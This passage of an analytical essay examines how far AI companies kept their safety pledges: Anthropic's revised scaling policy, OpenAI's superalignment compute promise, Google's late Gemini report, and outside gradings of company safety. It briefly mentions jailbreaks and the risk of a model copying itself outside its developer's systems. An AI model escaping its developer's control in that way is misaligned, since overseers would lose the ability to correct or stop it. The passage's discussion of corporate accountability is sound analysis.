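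In May 2025 Anthropic revised its security standard openly, but very late. It was about to apply its ASL-3 protections for the first time, and the standard required it to make model weights hard to steal. On 14 May it amended a footnote so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as employees with standing access to the systems that handle the weights. Eight days later it declared the protections active. Anthropic explained that few employees could steal a model and that an attacker was more likely to get dangerous help by tricking the public version. That reasoning may be sound, but Anthropic has not shown that it could have met the original standard.

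### What version 3.0 removed and what replaced it

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Much of what the company had promised to do alone is now in the second category.

| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.2 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
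|---|---|---|---|
| Protections are not ready for a dangerous model | Pause training or delay release | Use stopgaps that give equal assurance; failing that, withdraw the model or delete its weights, and pause training of models as strong | Publish the risks and the reasons for going ahead; promise a delay only in certain competitive situations |
| Rivals take less care | Keep to the policy, except in an extreme emergency | May lower its own protections | No promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations alone |
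| Security against hackers working for states | To define later | Required before the most dangerous abilities | Recommended for the whole industry |

Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place, and it promised to maintain ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological misuse. It also took on a new duty to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that are "not hard commitments" but on which it grades itself publicly. Another new duty is to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must cover the dangers of Anthropic's models, including some that it uses only internally, and Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits justify those dangers. In limited circumstances, an outside organisation must review the report.

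A few promises to delay remain in an appendix. They concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined as able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it can't yet make such an argument but has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can.

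Williams and Freund, two researchers at the think tank GovAI, explain that under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong protections and could lower them if others were careless. Now it starts from weaker protections and will raise them if others do, or if it has a clear lead. Neither promise to delay applies in a close race with at least one careless competitor, the situation people worry about.

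### Anthropic's reasons

One of the three reasons Anthropic (2026) gave for the change was that its tests had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high either. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and such trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished. A company in this position would have trouble persuading anyone else that it was time to stop.

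The second reason was that governments had moved slowly and policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. The third was that a single company might find the highest protections impossible to achieve. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic adds in the policy that if one developer paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace.

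Anthropic says it could also have defined the higher safety levels so loosely that it could easily comply. It had left those levels mostly undefined, so few outsiders could have objected with much confidence. It decided that this would betray the intention of the policy. That counts in its favour, because loose definitions would have made the pledge look intact.

The third reason is awkward, though, because the difficulty was not new. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had helped the testing organisation METR devise such policies in 2023, before he joined Anthropic. In his defence of the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he recalls thinking at the time that security against state attackers was out of reach if powerful AI came very soon. He still thought it worth agreeing that such security was desirable, and he thought people would "figure something out". On Hawley's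 account, trustworthiness requires caution in making promises as well as diligence in keeping them, and the original policy does badly on caution.

### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, so he is not disinterested, but he concedes more than Anthropic did in the announcement. He accepts that people could easily think the company had bound itself to pause, and writes that "Anthropic is responsible for that". He says he never saw a voluntary pause as a core goal of these policies. He wanted them to push companies to build protections, give lawmakers tested practices to copy, and produce agreement about the risks.

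By his account, the policy did the first of these quite well. Many teams at Anthropic had to cooperate to make its models resist chemical and biological weapons jailbreaks (tricks to get around a model's refusals), and the public target got them to do it. But the next targets were too far off to give anyone a useful plan, and he thinks rigid promises can commit a company to work that does little for safety.

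His most interesting argument is that people are likely to write more candid reports when a candid answer does not shut down the business. Under the old policy, if Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to pause or slow down, which he thinks would have badly damaged the company for little public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the dangerous abilities, though he doesn't think anyone gave in to it.

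This is plausible, and it should worry anyone who relies on a company to evaluate its own models. But it is a strange argument for removing the pledge, because the pledge must have some force if it puts pressure on the people measuring the danger. The threat of losing customers can also distort their judgement, and version 3.0 does not reduce that pressure. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and had outsiders do the measuring. Karnofsky answers that outside review is still an experiment and that suitable reviewers with no ties to Anthropic are hard to find.

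### Whether people had relied on the pledge

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change may have been right but still broke promises that people had relied on. He bases much of his case on what Anthropic's staff used to say. When a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher there, replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the bold-type pledge and called such criticism lazy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, reports that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens.

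Hubinger replies that he was answering a narrower complaint. The policy did state clearly where the lines were, and he had not claimed that Anthropic would never move them. That is a fair reading of the exchange by itself. But the critic wanted to know when the company would stop, and a line its leaders can move when they reach it doesn't establish that.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commenter wrote that many people had made career decisions based on the pledge. Karnofsky guessed that there was some truth in this, but said he had seen surprisingly little about who promised what to whom, and who acted on it. His request for specifics is reasonable, because most of the evidence is private conversation that outsiders can't examine.

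The best evidence comes from another employee, Drake Thomas, whom Mowshowitz quotes. Thomas supports version 3.0 and thinks critics have taken Hubinger's remark out of context. But he says that the 2023 text and many employees' statements presented the commitments as "much more ironclad" than they proved to be, which showed poor judgement and deserves criticism. He counts himself among those who acted poorly. Asked whether Anthropic had used the commitments to recruit people worried about safety, he agreed that they had played some part. He disagreed that they had weakened the case for regulation, because they were meant to show that such rules could work and so make them easier to pass. An employee has little reason to admit these things about his own company unless they are true.

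Some outsiders expected the policy to make a pause more likely, and so did Paul Christiano, whom Anthropic credits with helping to develop the idea behind it. He wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that policies like Anthropic's reduced risk partly by "increasing the probability of a pause" if protections were late.

On the evidence, Anthropic openly went back on its promise before it fell due. It did follow its own procedure for changing the policy, and Karnofsky maintains that it had not yet gone ahead with a high-risk system, so it had not done what it promised not to do. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the company was making "any kind of U-turn". But Anthropic had called the pledge a public commitment, told a government that it was acting unilaterally and let its staff use the pledge to answer critics. People who heard this were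 entitled to take it as a promise, and they did not release Anthropic from it.

Habryka and Mowshowitz don't conclude from this that Anthropic should have kept the old policy. Habryka calls it unworkable and thinks the company was right to drop it, but says that people who break promises should still answer for it. These views are compatible. A builder who realises halfway through a job that the agreed price would bankrupt him may be right to stop, but the customer will still want compensation and will be more careful about the next quote.

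### Why an announced change is better than a hidden one

Both sides agree that Anthropic did better to announce the change than to hide it. Mowshowitz thanks the company for saying in advance that it would not keep its promises, and considers this more honest than breaking them silently later or rewriting the policy just before a release. Karnofsky also wanted to act early, because he thought a last-minute change would lead other developers to think they could scrap such commitments as soon as they became inconvenient.

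Williams and Freund consider three options for Anthropic. It could have kept the pledge and paused when the time came, but it would have fallen behind. It could have kept the pledge and used the footnote to avoid pausing, but that would have given it a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could admit that it would not pause alone, which is the option they prefer. They reacted badly to version 3.0 at first, and they still worry that some of the 11 other companies with similar policies will weaken theirs without publishing anything in return.

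Candour earns only limited credit, though. If an announcement were enough to turn any broken promise into an honest revision, a promise would bind a company only as long as the company wanted to keep it. Anthropic's descriptions of its own intentions are now easier to believe, but it can no longer reassure people about its future conduct by using the word "commit". Habryka suggests that it should say "intend" instead, and Mowshowitz agrees.

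Anthropic has kept revising the policy, and it logs the changes publicly. In April 2026 it spelled out that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. In the July 2026 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases where it has made no promise. That edition also changes the threshold for a highly capable model, which Anthropic had already reworded in April. Under the new wording, the threshold is not crossed if AI tools make progress much faster than it would otherwise have been but the overall pace is steady or slowing. Anthropic explained that a steady trend might well continue without speeding up. That may be true, but Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend on this threshold, which Anthropic itself defines.

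### OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much cleverer than themselves. The company promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years. This was an unusually good promise, because computing power is the scarcest thing an AI company has and a number is much easier to check than a statement of concern.

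Ten months later both leaders resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that it had never received anything close to 20 per cent and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests.

Sam Altman replied to Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do on safety and was committed to doing it. In August 2024, after questions from US senators, he said the company was committed to giving at least 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company", and presented this as what it had said in July 2023. But the original pledge was for research on controlling superhuman AI. "Safety efforts" could also cover worthwhile but different work, such as filters that stop today's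 chatbot from giving out dangerous recipes.

The original promise was also smaller than it sounded. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, the pledge came to 20 units. If the company had 1,000 units four years later, those 20 would be 2 per cent of the total. OpenAI could have met the pledge while devoting a shrinking share of its computing power to the problem. It could also point out that the four years run until July 2027, and that it never promised a fifth in any one year.

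Even on that reading, the company does not seem to have been keeping the promise if the team doing the work could not get the computing power it asked for. The reports rely on unnamed sources, but OpenAI did not publish a breakdown that would have refuted them. The later statement looks like a quiet change, because Altman restated the promise in broader terms without acknowledging the difference. Anthropic weakened a more important pledge, but people could learn of the change without comparing old documents.

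### Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google was accused of publishing a safety report too late. Under the White House commitments of 2023, it had agreed to publish a report on each significant new model that covered the model's safety tests. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without such a report. Within days anyone could use the model for free.

Google said that the release was "experimental", that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. In mid-April it published a short report that critics called thin, and at the end of the month a fuller one. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the promises it had made at Seoul. Google answered that it was fulfilling those commitments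 and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

Whether Google broke its word depends on whether an experimental release counts as a release. The White House text has no exception for experiments, and the reason for publishing safety tests, that people are about to use the model, applied here. Google's distinction would make sense for a trial with a few hundred testers, but if it covered products open to the public, a company could postpone any report by calling the release experimental. So the critics seem right that Google was late, by about a month for the full report.

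But publishing late is a less serious failing than not testing, and nobody has shown that Google skipped its tests. The case is better evidence of how Google weighs publication against a launch date than of whether it would release a model it knew to be dangerous. Some accounts of the dispute confuse the two.

### Arguing that a company is untrustworthy

One of the fullest attempts to draw a general conclusion about Anthropic from such episodes is "Unless its governance changes, Anthropic is untrustworthy", a post that the AI safety campaigner Mikhail Samin published in late 2025, before version 3.0 of the RSP. Samin argues that Anthropic's leaders gave early supporters the impression that the company would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, and then advanced it. He also lists changes to the RSP, including the dropped promise about finances and the late amendment on insiders, and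 objects to Anthropic's lobbying and its former use of secret agreements that stopped departing staff from criticising it.

The items on this list vary greatly in strength as evidence. Anyone can check how the RSP changed by comparing two versions, but the alleged promise about the frontier rests largely on private conversations, and many employees deny that the company made it. Mowshowitz, who shared the impression that it had, concedes that Anthropic may not have strictly promised anything, but says that it knew what people believed and did not correct them. That is a serious complaint, but it is about candour rather than a broken promise. A critic who calls both "broken promises" makes it easy for the company to rebut the weaker charge and ignore the stronger one.

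Richard Ngo, a researcher formerly at OpenAI, objected that the post gives no standard of comparison. Anthropic might be untrustworthy compared with a close friend, an ordinary software company, OpenAI or an ideal developer of dangerous technology, and most companies would fail some of these tests. Without a standard, a reader can't tell whether the evidence is damning or normal. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. A critic of Google's delay that spring should say how it compares with OpenAI's omission.

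Ngo's objection is good, but it doesn't apply equally to everyone. An engineer choosing between job offers, or a government choosing a supplier, needs to know which company is most reliable. Someone deciding whether to leave any company unsupervised with a catastrophic risk needs to know whether it is reliable enough, and possibly none is. Samin's title suggests this second standard, since it names a condition the company would have to meet. If that is what he means, showing that OpenAI is worse wouldn't defend Anthropic. He would still have to say what conduct would be good enough, because otherwise any lapse would prove his case.

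To make a useful charge, a critic would therefore quote the promise, give the dates it was in force, describe what the company did, report its explanation, and say who could reasonably have relied on the promise. The critic would also look for evidence against the charge, such as promises the company kept when that was expensive, because readers can't learn much about a company's honesty from its broken promises alone.

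### Why companies that promise more have longer lists of failures

Even a careful list of broken promises can mislead people who use it to compare companies. Zach Stein-Perlman, who has tracked the companies' safety practices on his website AI Lab Watch, notes that companies that promise more tend to have more recorded failures, because a company can break only the promises it has made.

The number of broken promises that critics can be expected to record is roughly n × b × d, where n is the number of promises, b the share the company breaks and d the chance that somebody notices a breach. Suppose one company makes 40 precise promises and breaks a tenth of them, and outsiders notice 80 per cent of the breaches. Critics will record about three breaches. Suppose another company makes five vague promises and breaks two, and outsiders have a one-in-four chance of being able to show each breach.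 Critics will record half a breach on average, about a sixth as many, even though the second company breaks four times the share of its promises.

Comparing companies by the promises they are known to have broken can make the more open ones look worse. Anthropic's late round of tests is on record because Anthropic reported it. A company that set no deadline could not have missed one, and a company that missed a deadline without reporting it would probably have escaped notice.

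If critics punish only broken promises, the safest course for a company is to promise nothing. Karnofsky writes that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" policy in 2023 had he known how people would regard later changes. Mowshowitz replies, in effect, that a company that could drop commitments without angering anyone would have no reason to keep the burdensome ones. Both are right, and the remedy is to judge companies that never made the promise at least as harshly. For a promise to pause, that means asking every developer what it would do if its protections were not ready, and recording refusals to answer alongside broken pledges.

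Comparing companies on promises they all made also helps. At Seoul, sixteen organisations agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, and anyone can check whether each one did. A signatory that published no framework would have no pause pledge to break, but it would still have missed the deadline.

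## Responsibility: what companies owe for large risks and how outsiders grade them

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, count twelve companies that kept the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework and six that did not, including some that joined after the summit. The six include Mistral, the leading French developer, and Zhipu, now called Z.ai. It is fair to mark them down for this, but a company's responsibilities go beyond its promises. Never having signed anything would not excuse a developer for releasing a model that helped someone start an epidemic.

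### Causing harm, answering for it and preventing it

People mean at least three things when they call a company responsible for a harm. They may mean it helped cause the harm. They may mean it is answerable, so others can fairly demand an explanation and, if the explanation is poor, blame the company or ask for compensation. Or, before anything has gone wrong, they may mean it has a duty to prevent the harm, as a lifeguard is responsible for the swimmers.

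Causing a harm is different from being to blame for it. A driver who hits a child running out from behind a van has caused the injury, but she may have a full defence if she was driving slowly and watching the road. A lifeguard who falls asleep has to answer for a drowning, even though the current caused it.

On most accounts, people are responsible for an outcome only if they helped to bring it about, could have foreseen it and were free to act otherwise, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012). A company that calls its product possibly catastrophic and builds it anyway has more or less conceded that it can foresee the outcome. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who had defended its pause pledge, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent, City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest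 safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported. He added that the risk from current models was low, and that he was worried about AI systems that help to build ever more capable successors. Anthropic would find it hard to argue afterwards that it could not have foreseen a catastrophe of that kind.

Whether companies are free to stop is more debatable. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, told the same newspaper in a personal capacity that commercial pressure was one reason companies kept going. But that pressure doesn't force them to continue. A company that stopped building frontier models would lose a lot of money, and perhaps its independence, but we don't usually excuse people for endangering others because the alternative was expensive.

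A company would have the most room to dispute whether it caused the harm. When many people contribute to a harm, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible, which philosophers call the problem of "many hands". The encyclopedia's example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. Software errors, thin testing, exaggerated claims of reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports all played a part, and investigators found it hard to blame any one person. An engineered epidemic could involve even more contributors: the attacker, the model's developer, a second developer whose model filled the gaps, and the laboratory that supplied the materials.

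Anthropic (2026) has proposed a legal definition that handles this fairly well. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a model "will materially contribute to significant death, injury, or damage". The developer would not have to be the only or even the main cause. The definition follows existing California law, and Anthropic deserves credit for recommending wording that doesn't let developers avoid responsibility by blaming their users.

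For the largest risks, though, holding a company accountable afterwards does little good, since nobody can do so if everyone is dead. The duty to prevent the harm therefore matters most. A company can take on that duty by making a promise, as Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Policy, but the duty can also come from creating the danger. Someone who keeps a tiger has to fence it in whether or not they have promised the neighbours anything. On this view, a company that weakens its safety framework still has a duty to prevent the harm, even though it has given up a promise to do so.

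A company can also start answering for its risks before anything goes wrong. Anthropic does this in its Risk Reports, which give outsiders something to dispute while that can still make a difference.

### The argument for staying at the frontier

If a company believes that its product might kill everybody, the obvious way to do its duty is not to build it. Companies that build it anyway usually argue that stepping aside would make things worse. According to Dubach, a blogger who has worked through many of Dario Amodei's essays and interviews, Anthropic's founding thesis is that powerful AI is coming whether or not safety-minded companies are at the frontier, so they had better be there. Anthropic calls this "a calculated bet" in a passage that the forum commenter kouteiheika quotes with some scorn.

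The bet starts from the premise that others will build the technology anyway. This is hard to deny, since several rich companies in at least two countries are working on it. But it also matters when they build it and how well prepared everyone is by then, and another strong competitor gives the others a reason to hurry. The premise is also partly self-fulfilling, because each company that acts on it makes it truer for the others. Even if the premise is true, the company is still responsible for its own actions, just as a getaway driver is still guilty if the gang had a second driver available.

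Next, the company has to be more careful than whoever would take its place. In 2015, OpenAI's founders thought they would be more careful than Google, and Anthropic's founders thought the same about OpenAI when they left to start their own company. Both groups may have been right, but the result was three companies racing where there might have been one. Being more careful than rivals is also a low bar. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) ranked Anthropic first of nine companies on safety but gave it a D+ for its preparations against the most extreme risks.

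Finally, being at the frontier is supposed to give a company influence over rivals and governments, and there is decent evidence that it does. Williams and Freund write that companies' safety frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, and Anthropic's policy was an early model for such frameworks. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic had pressed for transparency laws, export controls on chips and data on AI's effects on jobs. He conceded these were not enough, but thought the risks had become undeniable since Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview showed what AI could do to computer security.

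That last example supports both sides, since Anthropic drew attention to the danger by building it. It is also unclear how much of the influence requires a frontier model. METR, for example, helped devise these frameworks, though it tests models and doesn't sell them. A company can also use its influence badly. One reviewer for the index thought that Anthropic's retreat on its own framework had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

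The premises depend on one another. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent without the careful company. If it joins the race, it has a one-in-four chance of building the decisive system, with only a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe if it does. If nothing else changes, joining lowers the overall risk to 17.5 per cent (a quarter of 10 plus three-quarters of 20) and is the responsible thing to do. But if the extra competition makes the others hurry and raises their risk to 24 per cent, the overall risk is 20.5 per cent, slightly worse than if the careful company had stayed out. If its influence instead lowers the others' risk to 16 per cent, the overall risk is 14.5 per cent.

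A company that is twice as careful as its rivals can still make matters worse by competing with them. Whether it does depends on how the rivals react, which nobody has measured. The argument that a company should build a dangerous technology because it is more careful than its rivals is therefore much less secure than its popularity suggests, though I would not call it a rationalisation, as some critics do. Its defenders should also accept that outsiders are entitled to check how careful a company is when it uses that care to justify building the technology.

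### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026. Its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June, from company documents, research papers, test results, news reports and a 35-question survey of the companies. They sorted the indicators into six domains:

- Risk assessment covers the dangerous-capability tests that companies ran on their current models, and who checked them.
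- Current harms covers results on safety benchmarks, privacy, recent incidents and, for the first time, military use.
- Safety frameworks covers the published policies.
- Existential safety covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- Governance and accountability covers company structure and protection for whistleblowers.
- Information sharing covers what companies publish about their models and how they deal with governments.

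Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get the overall score. An A is worth 4, a B 3, a C 2, a D 1 and an F 0, and a plus or minus changes the value by 0.3.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
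|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
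| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Averaging Anthropic's six letter grades roughly reproduces its overall score. The grades are worth 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55, and the published score is 2.66. Each of the nine published scores is higher than the average of that company's letter grades, as one would expect if the institute rounds each domain down to the letter grade below.

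The overall grades fit the same rule. Anthropic's 2.66 became a C+ (2.3) although it is much closer to a B- (2.7), and xAI's 0.65 became an F although it is closer to a D-. With ordinary rounding, Anthropic would have received a B-, and headlines that no company beat a C+ would have been wrong. The numbers are a better guide than the letters, though they also depend on a few people's judgement.

Averaging also hides low grades on existential safety, the domain that covers controlling very powerful AI. It counts for a sixth of the total, the same as information sharing, so Anthropic's B+ for information sharing makes up for much of its D+ on existential safety. A reader who mainly fears a catastrophe might want existential safety to count for half and each of the other domains for a tenth. Using the published letter grades, Anthropic would then score 2.05 and OpenAI 1.78, so Anthropic would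 still lead, but with a C. It is doubtful whether any average makes sense here, because good grades in other domains don't make up for missing protections against a catastrophe.

The reviewers also set their own weights within each domain, so one expert might judge existential safety mainly by a company's strategy and another by its published research. This lets them concentrate on what they think matters. But the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether Google DeepMind's C- for governance reflects broad agreement or a split between a B and an F.

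The reviewers' written comments are more informative than the letter grades. On existential safety, they found that even the top three companies had "no explicit safety strategy", and ranked them above the rest because they had done more research and supported outside researchers. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". Another objected to relying on interpretability, the attempt to read a model's internal workings, because "detection is not prevention". That is a little unfair, since detection is still worth having. But it helps only if somebody will act on it, and the four leading companies have all weakened their promises to pause.

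The top three companies all got a C+ in risk assessment. The reviewers noted that no company had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helps people do harm. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished some of their tests only after its staff had been using the model widely for a while, which is late for risks that begin inside the company, such as a model copying itself outside the company's systems.

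### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) took a narrower approach in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They broke the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each in the commitments' own words, and applied them to all 16 companies that had signed by July 2024. A company got a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator and agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest by discussion and published every score with its justification, so readers can identify the scores they disagree with.

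OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83 per cent. Anthropic scored 80 per cent, Google 77 and Microsoft 73, and Apple came last with 13. The average was 53 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where they averaged 17 per cent and eleven scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest there, with two of the three available points each.

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company protects its weights, not that the weights were unprotected. Companies have good reasons not to publish details of their defences, since thieves could use them. Of the eight commitments, only the one on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Wang and colleagues reply that companies could disclose more without helping thieves much, and point out that for each of the three indicators at least one company had done so.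 Some of the companies that scored zero hardly develop models of their own, so the commitment to protect weights never suited them very well.

The high scores also need careful reading. The highest, 92 per cent for marking AI-generated sound and images, is due in large part to companies that generate neither and got the points automatically. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. They credited any constructive step, even if the company contradicted it elsewhere, because the commitments were too vague to support a stricter test.

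They also ignored leaks and press reports. This was fair in that each company controlled its own score, but it meant that Fortune's reporting on the computing power OpenAI withheld from its superalignment team could not count against the company. OpenAI lost the point for empowering its trust and safety teams anyway. Its 83 per cent is best read as the share of these promises for which it could show some action, and is a poor measure of how much it did.

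### Grading the wording of safety frameworks

Stelling and colleagues did their study for SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in managing AI risks. They scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn mostly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33, and the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest with 8.

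These scores are very low, but Stelling and colleagues chose a standard that older industries took decades to reach. A more useful figure is 51 per cent, the score of a hypothetical company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion. A company that says it can't do better would have to explain why it can't do what a competitor already does. None of the twelve companies reached 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

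The Future of Life Institute borrowed SaferAI's scheme for its own frameworks domain but left the grading to its panel, which gave Anthropic a B-, while SaferAI gave it 34 per cent. Some of the difference may come from timing, because SaferAI assessed the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy and the panel had the 2026 one. Most of it is probably because much the same policy can get a B- when compared with other AI companies' policies and 34 per cent when compared with a nuclear operator's.

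SaferAI also put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, while the index put Meta well behind. They differ because SaferAI scored only the text of the frameworks, and DeepMind's relied more on phrases like "may be updated if deemed necessary". SaferAI's scores are therefore a good measure of what companies have committed to do, but not of what they actually do. For example, Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without the report on test results that its framework had promised. They also disclose that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, which came third. People who know the criteria can be expected to write a document that meets them, so this doesn't show bias, but it does show how a company can improve its score with good drafting.

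### What disclosure can and cannot show

All three gradings rely heavily on what companies choose to reveal. The institute says it has to assume official reports are truthful and finds it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. It left out spending on the security of model weights because companies rarely disclose it. Wang and colleagues tried to score weight security but mostly found that companies had disclosed nothing about it. So the public can learn almost nothing from the gradings about how well companies guard against the theft of a dangerous model, which is one of the main routes to a catastrophe.

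The survey raises the same problem. Five companies answered it, and the four that didn't (Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) have the four lowest scores. Careless companies may be less likely to answer, but not answering may also lower a company's score, because reviewers have less evidence in its favour and because answering is itself one of the ten indicators for information sharing. Both explanations are probably true to some extent, and the grades don't show how much each contributes.

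Companies can also raise their grades by publishing more. The Future of Life Institute's website lists ways companies could improve their future scores "with relatively modest effort", such as publishing a whistleblowing policy. Publication is useful because people can hold a company to a policy they can read, but a company that merely posts a policy it already had raises its grade without making anyone safer. A published ranking can also help companies engage in what one of the index's reviewers criticized as "safety-washing", where they promote their products as safer than the alternatives although the differences are marginal for the largest risks.

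eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns business customers not to treat the grades as certificates, since a company can score well on disclosure and still sell a model that misbehaves in a particular setting. One remedy is to test the models themselves. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports on a tracker that compares how models behave when they act as agents, and that found large differences between them. A company can't improve that kind of result by publishing a policy. But a test of today's model doesn't reveal what the company would do with a more dangerous one, which the frameworks are supposed to settle.

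### The graders' views and the Chinese companies

The institute isn't a neutral party. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that it has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, said when the index came out that companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". That is a harsh reading of policies like Anthropic's, which allow a release despite known risks if the company publishes its reasons. The institute's views also affect what it measures. Companies can gain credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement organised by the institute, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

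None of this makes the grades wrong. People who thought the risks were imaginary would have little reason to study the precautions, and a panel of industry executives would have a worse conflict of interest. SaferAI and the institute also agree that Anthropic and OpenAI lead and that both fall well short. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the institute used some of SaferAI's evidence.

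Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their model weights for anyone to download. It said that its customers can build in their own controls, and that it is dangerous for a handful of companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone. Mistral has a point about one indicator, which rewards companies for stopping users from retraining a model to remove its safeguards. A company can hardly do that once it has released the weights. But users removing safeguards is a real danger, and Whitehead reports that open-weight models did worst in the behavioural tests. Openness also doesn't explain why Mistral has not published the safety framework it promised at Seoul.

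The three Chinese companies in the index work under different rules from the US companies, which have mostly made voluntary commitments. Chinese law requires providers to file details of their algorithms, pass security assessments before launch and label AI-generated content, with fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of turnover. Regulators also use officially voluntary standards to judge compliance, which makes those standards close to compulsory. Chinese companies therefore have less reason to publish promises of their own, so a grader who counts promises will underrate them.

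The Future of Life Institute tries to correct for this by giving its reviewers a summary of the Chinese rules for each domain. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025) said that these rules gave Chinese firms stronger baseline accountability than Western firms on some indicators. The 2026 edition attributed Z.ai's and Alibaba Cloud's marks for frameworks and governance largely to regulation rather than to the companies' own initiative. As with Alder and Birch, this distinction matters mainly where no rules apply. That is the case for the largest risks, since the institute found no binding national rule in China that explicitly addresses the dangers of frontier AI.

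## Which actions count as evidence: costly signals, warnings and calls for a pause

Where no law applies, outsiders have to predict a company's conduct from what it has said and done, and some of that record is much better evidence than the rest. Almost every frontier AI company says it takes safety seriously, so outsiders can't use that statement to tell the companies apart, though it may be true of all of them.

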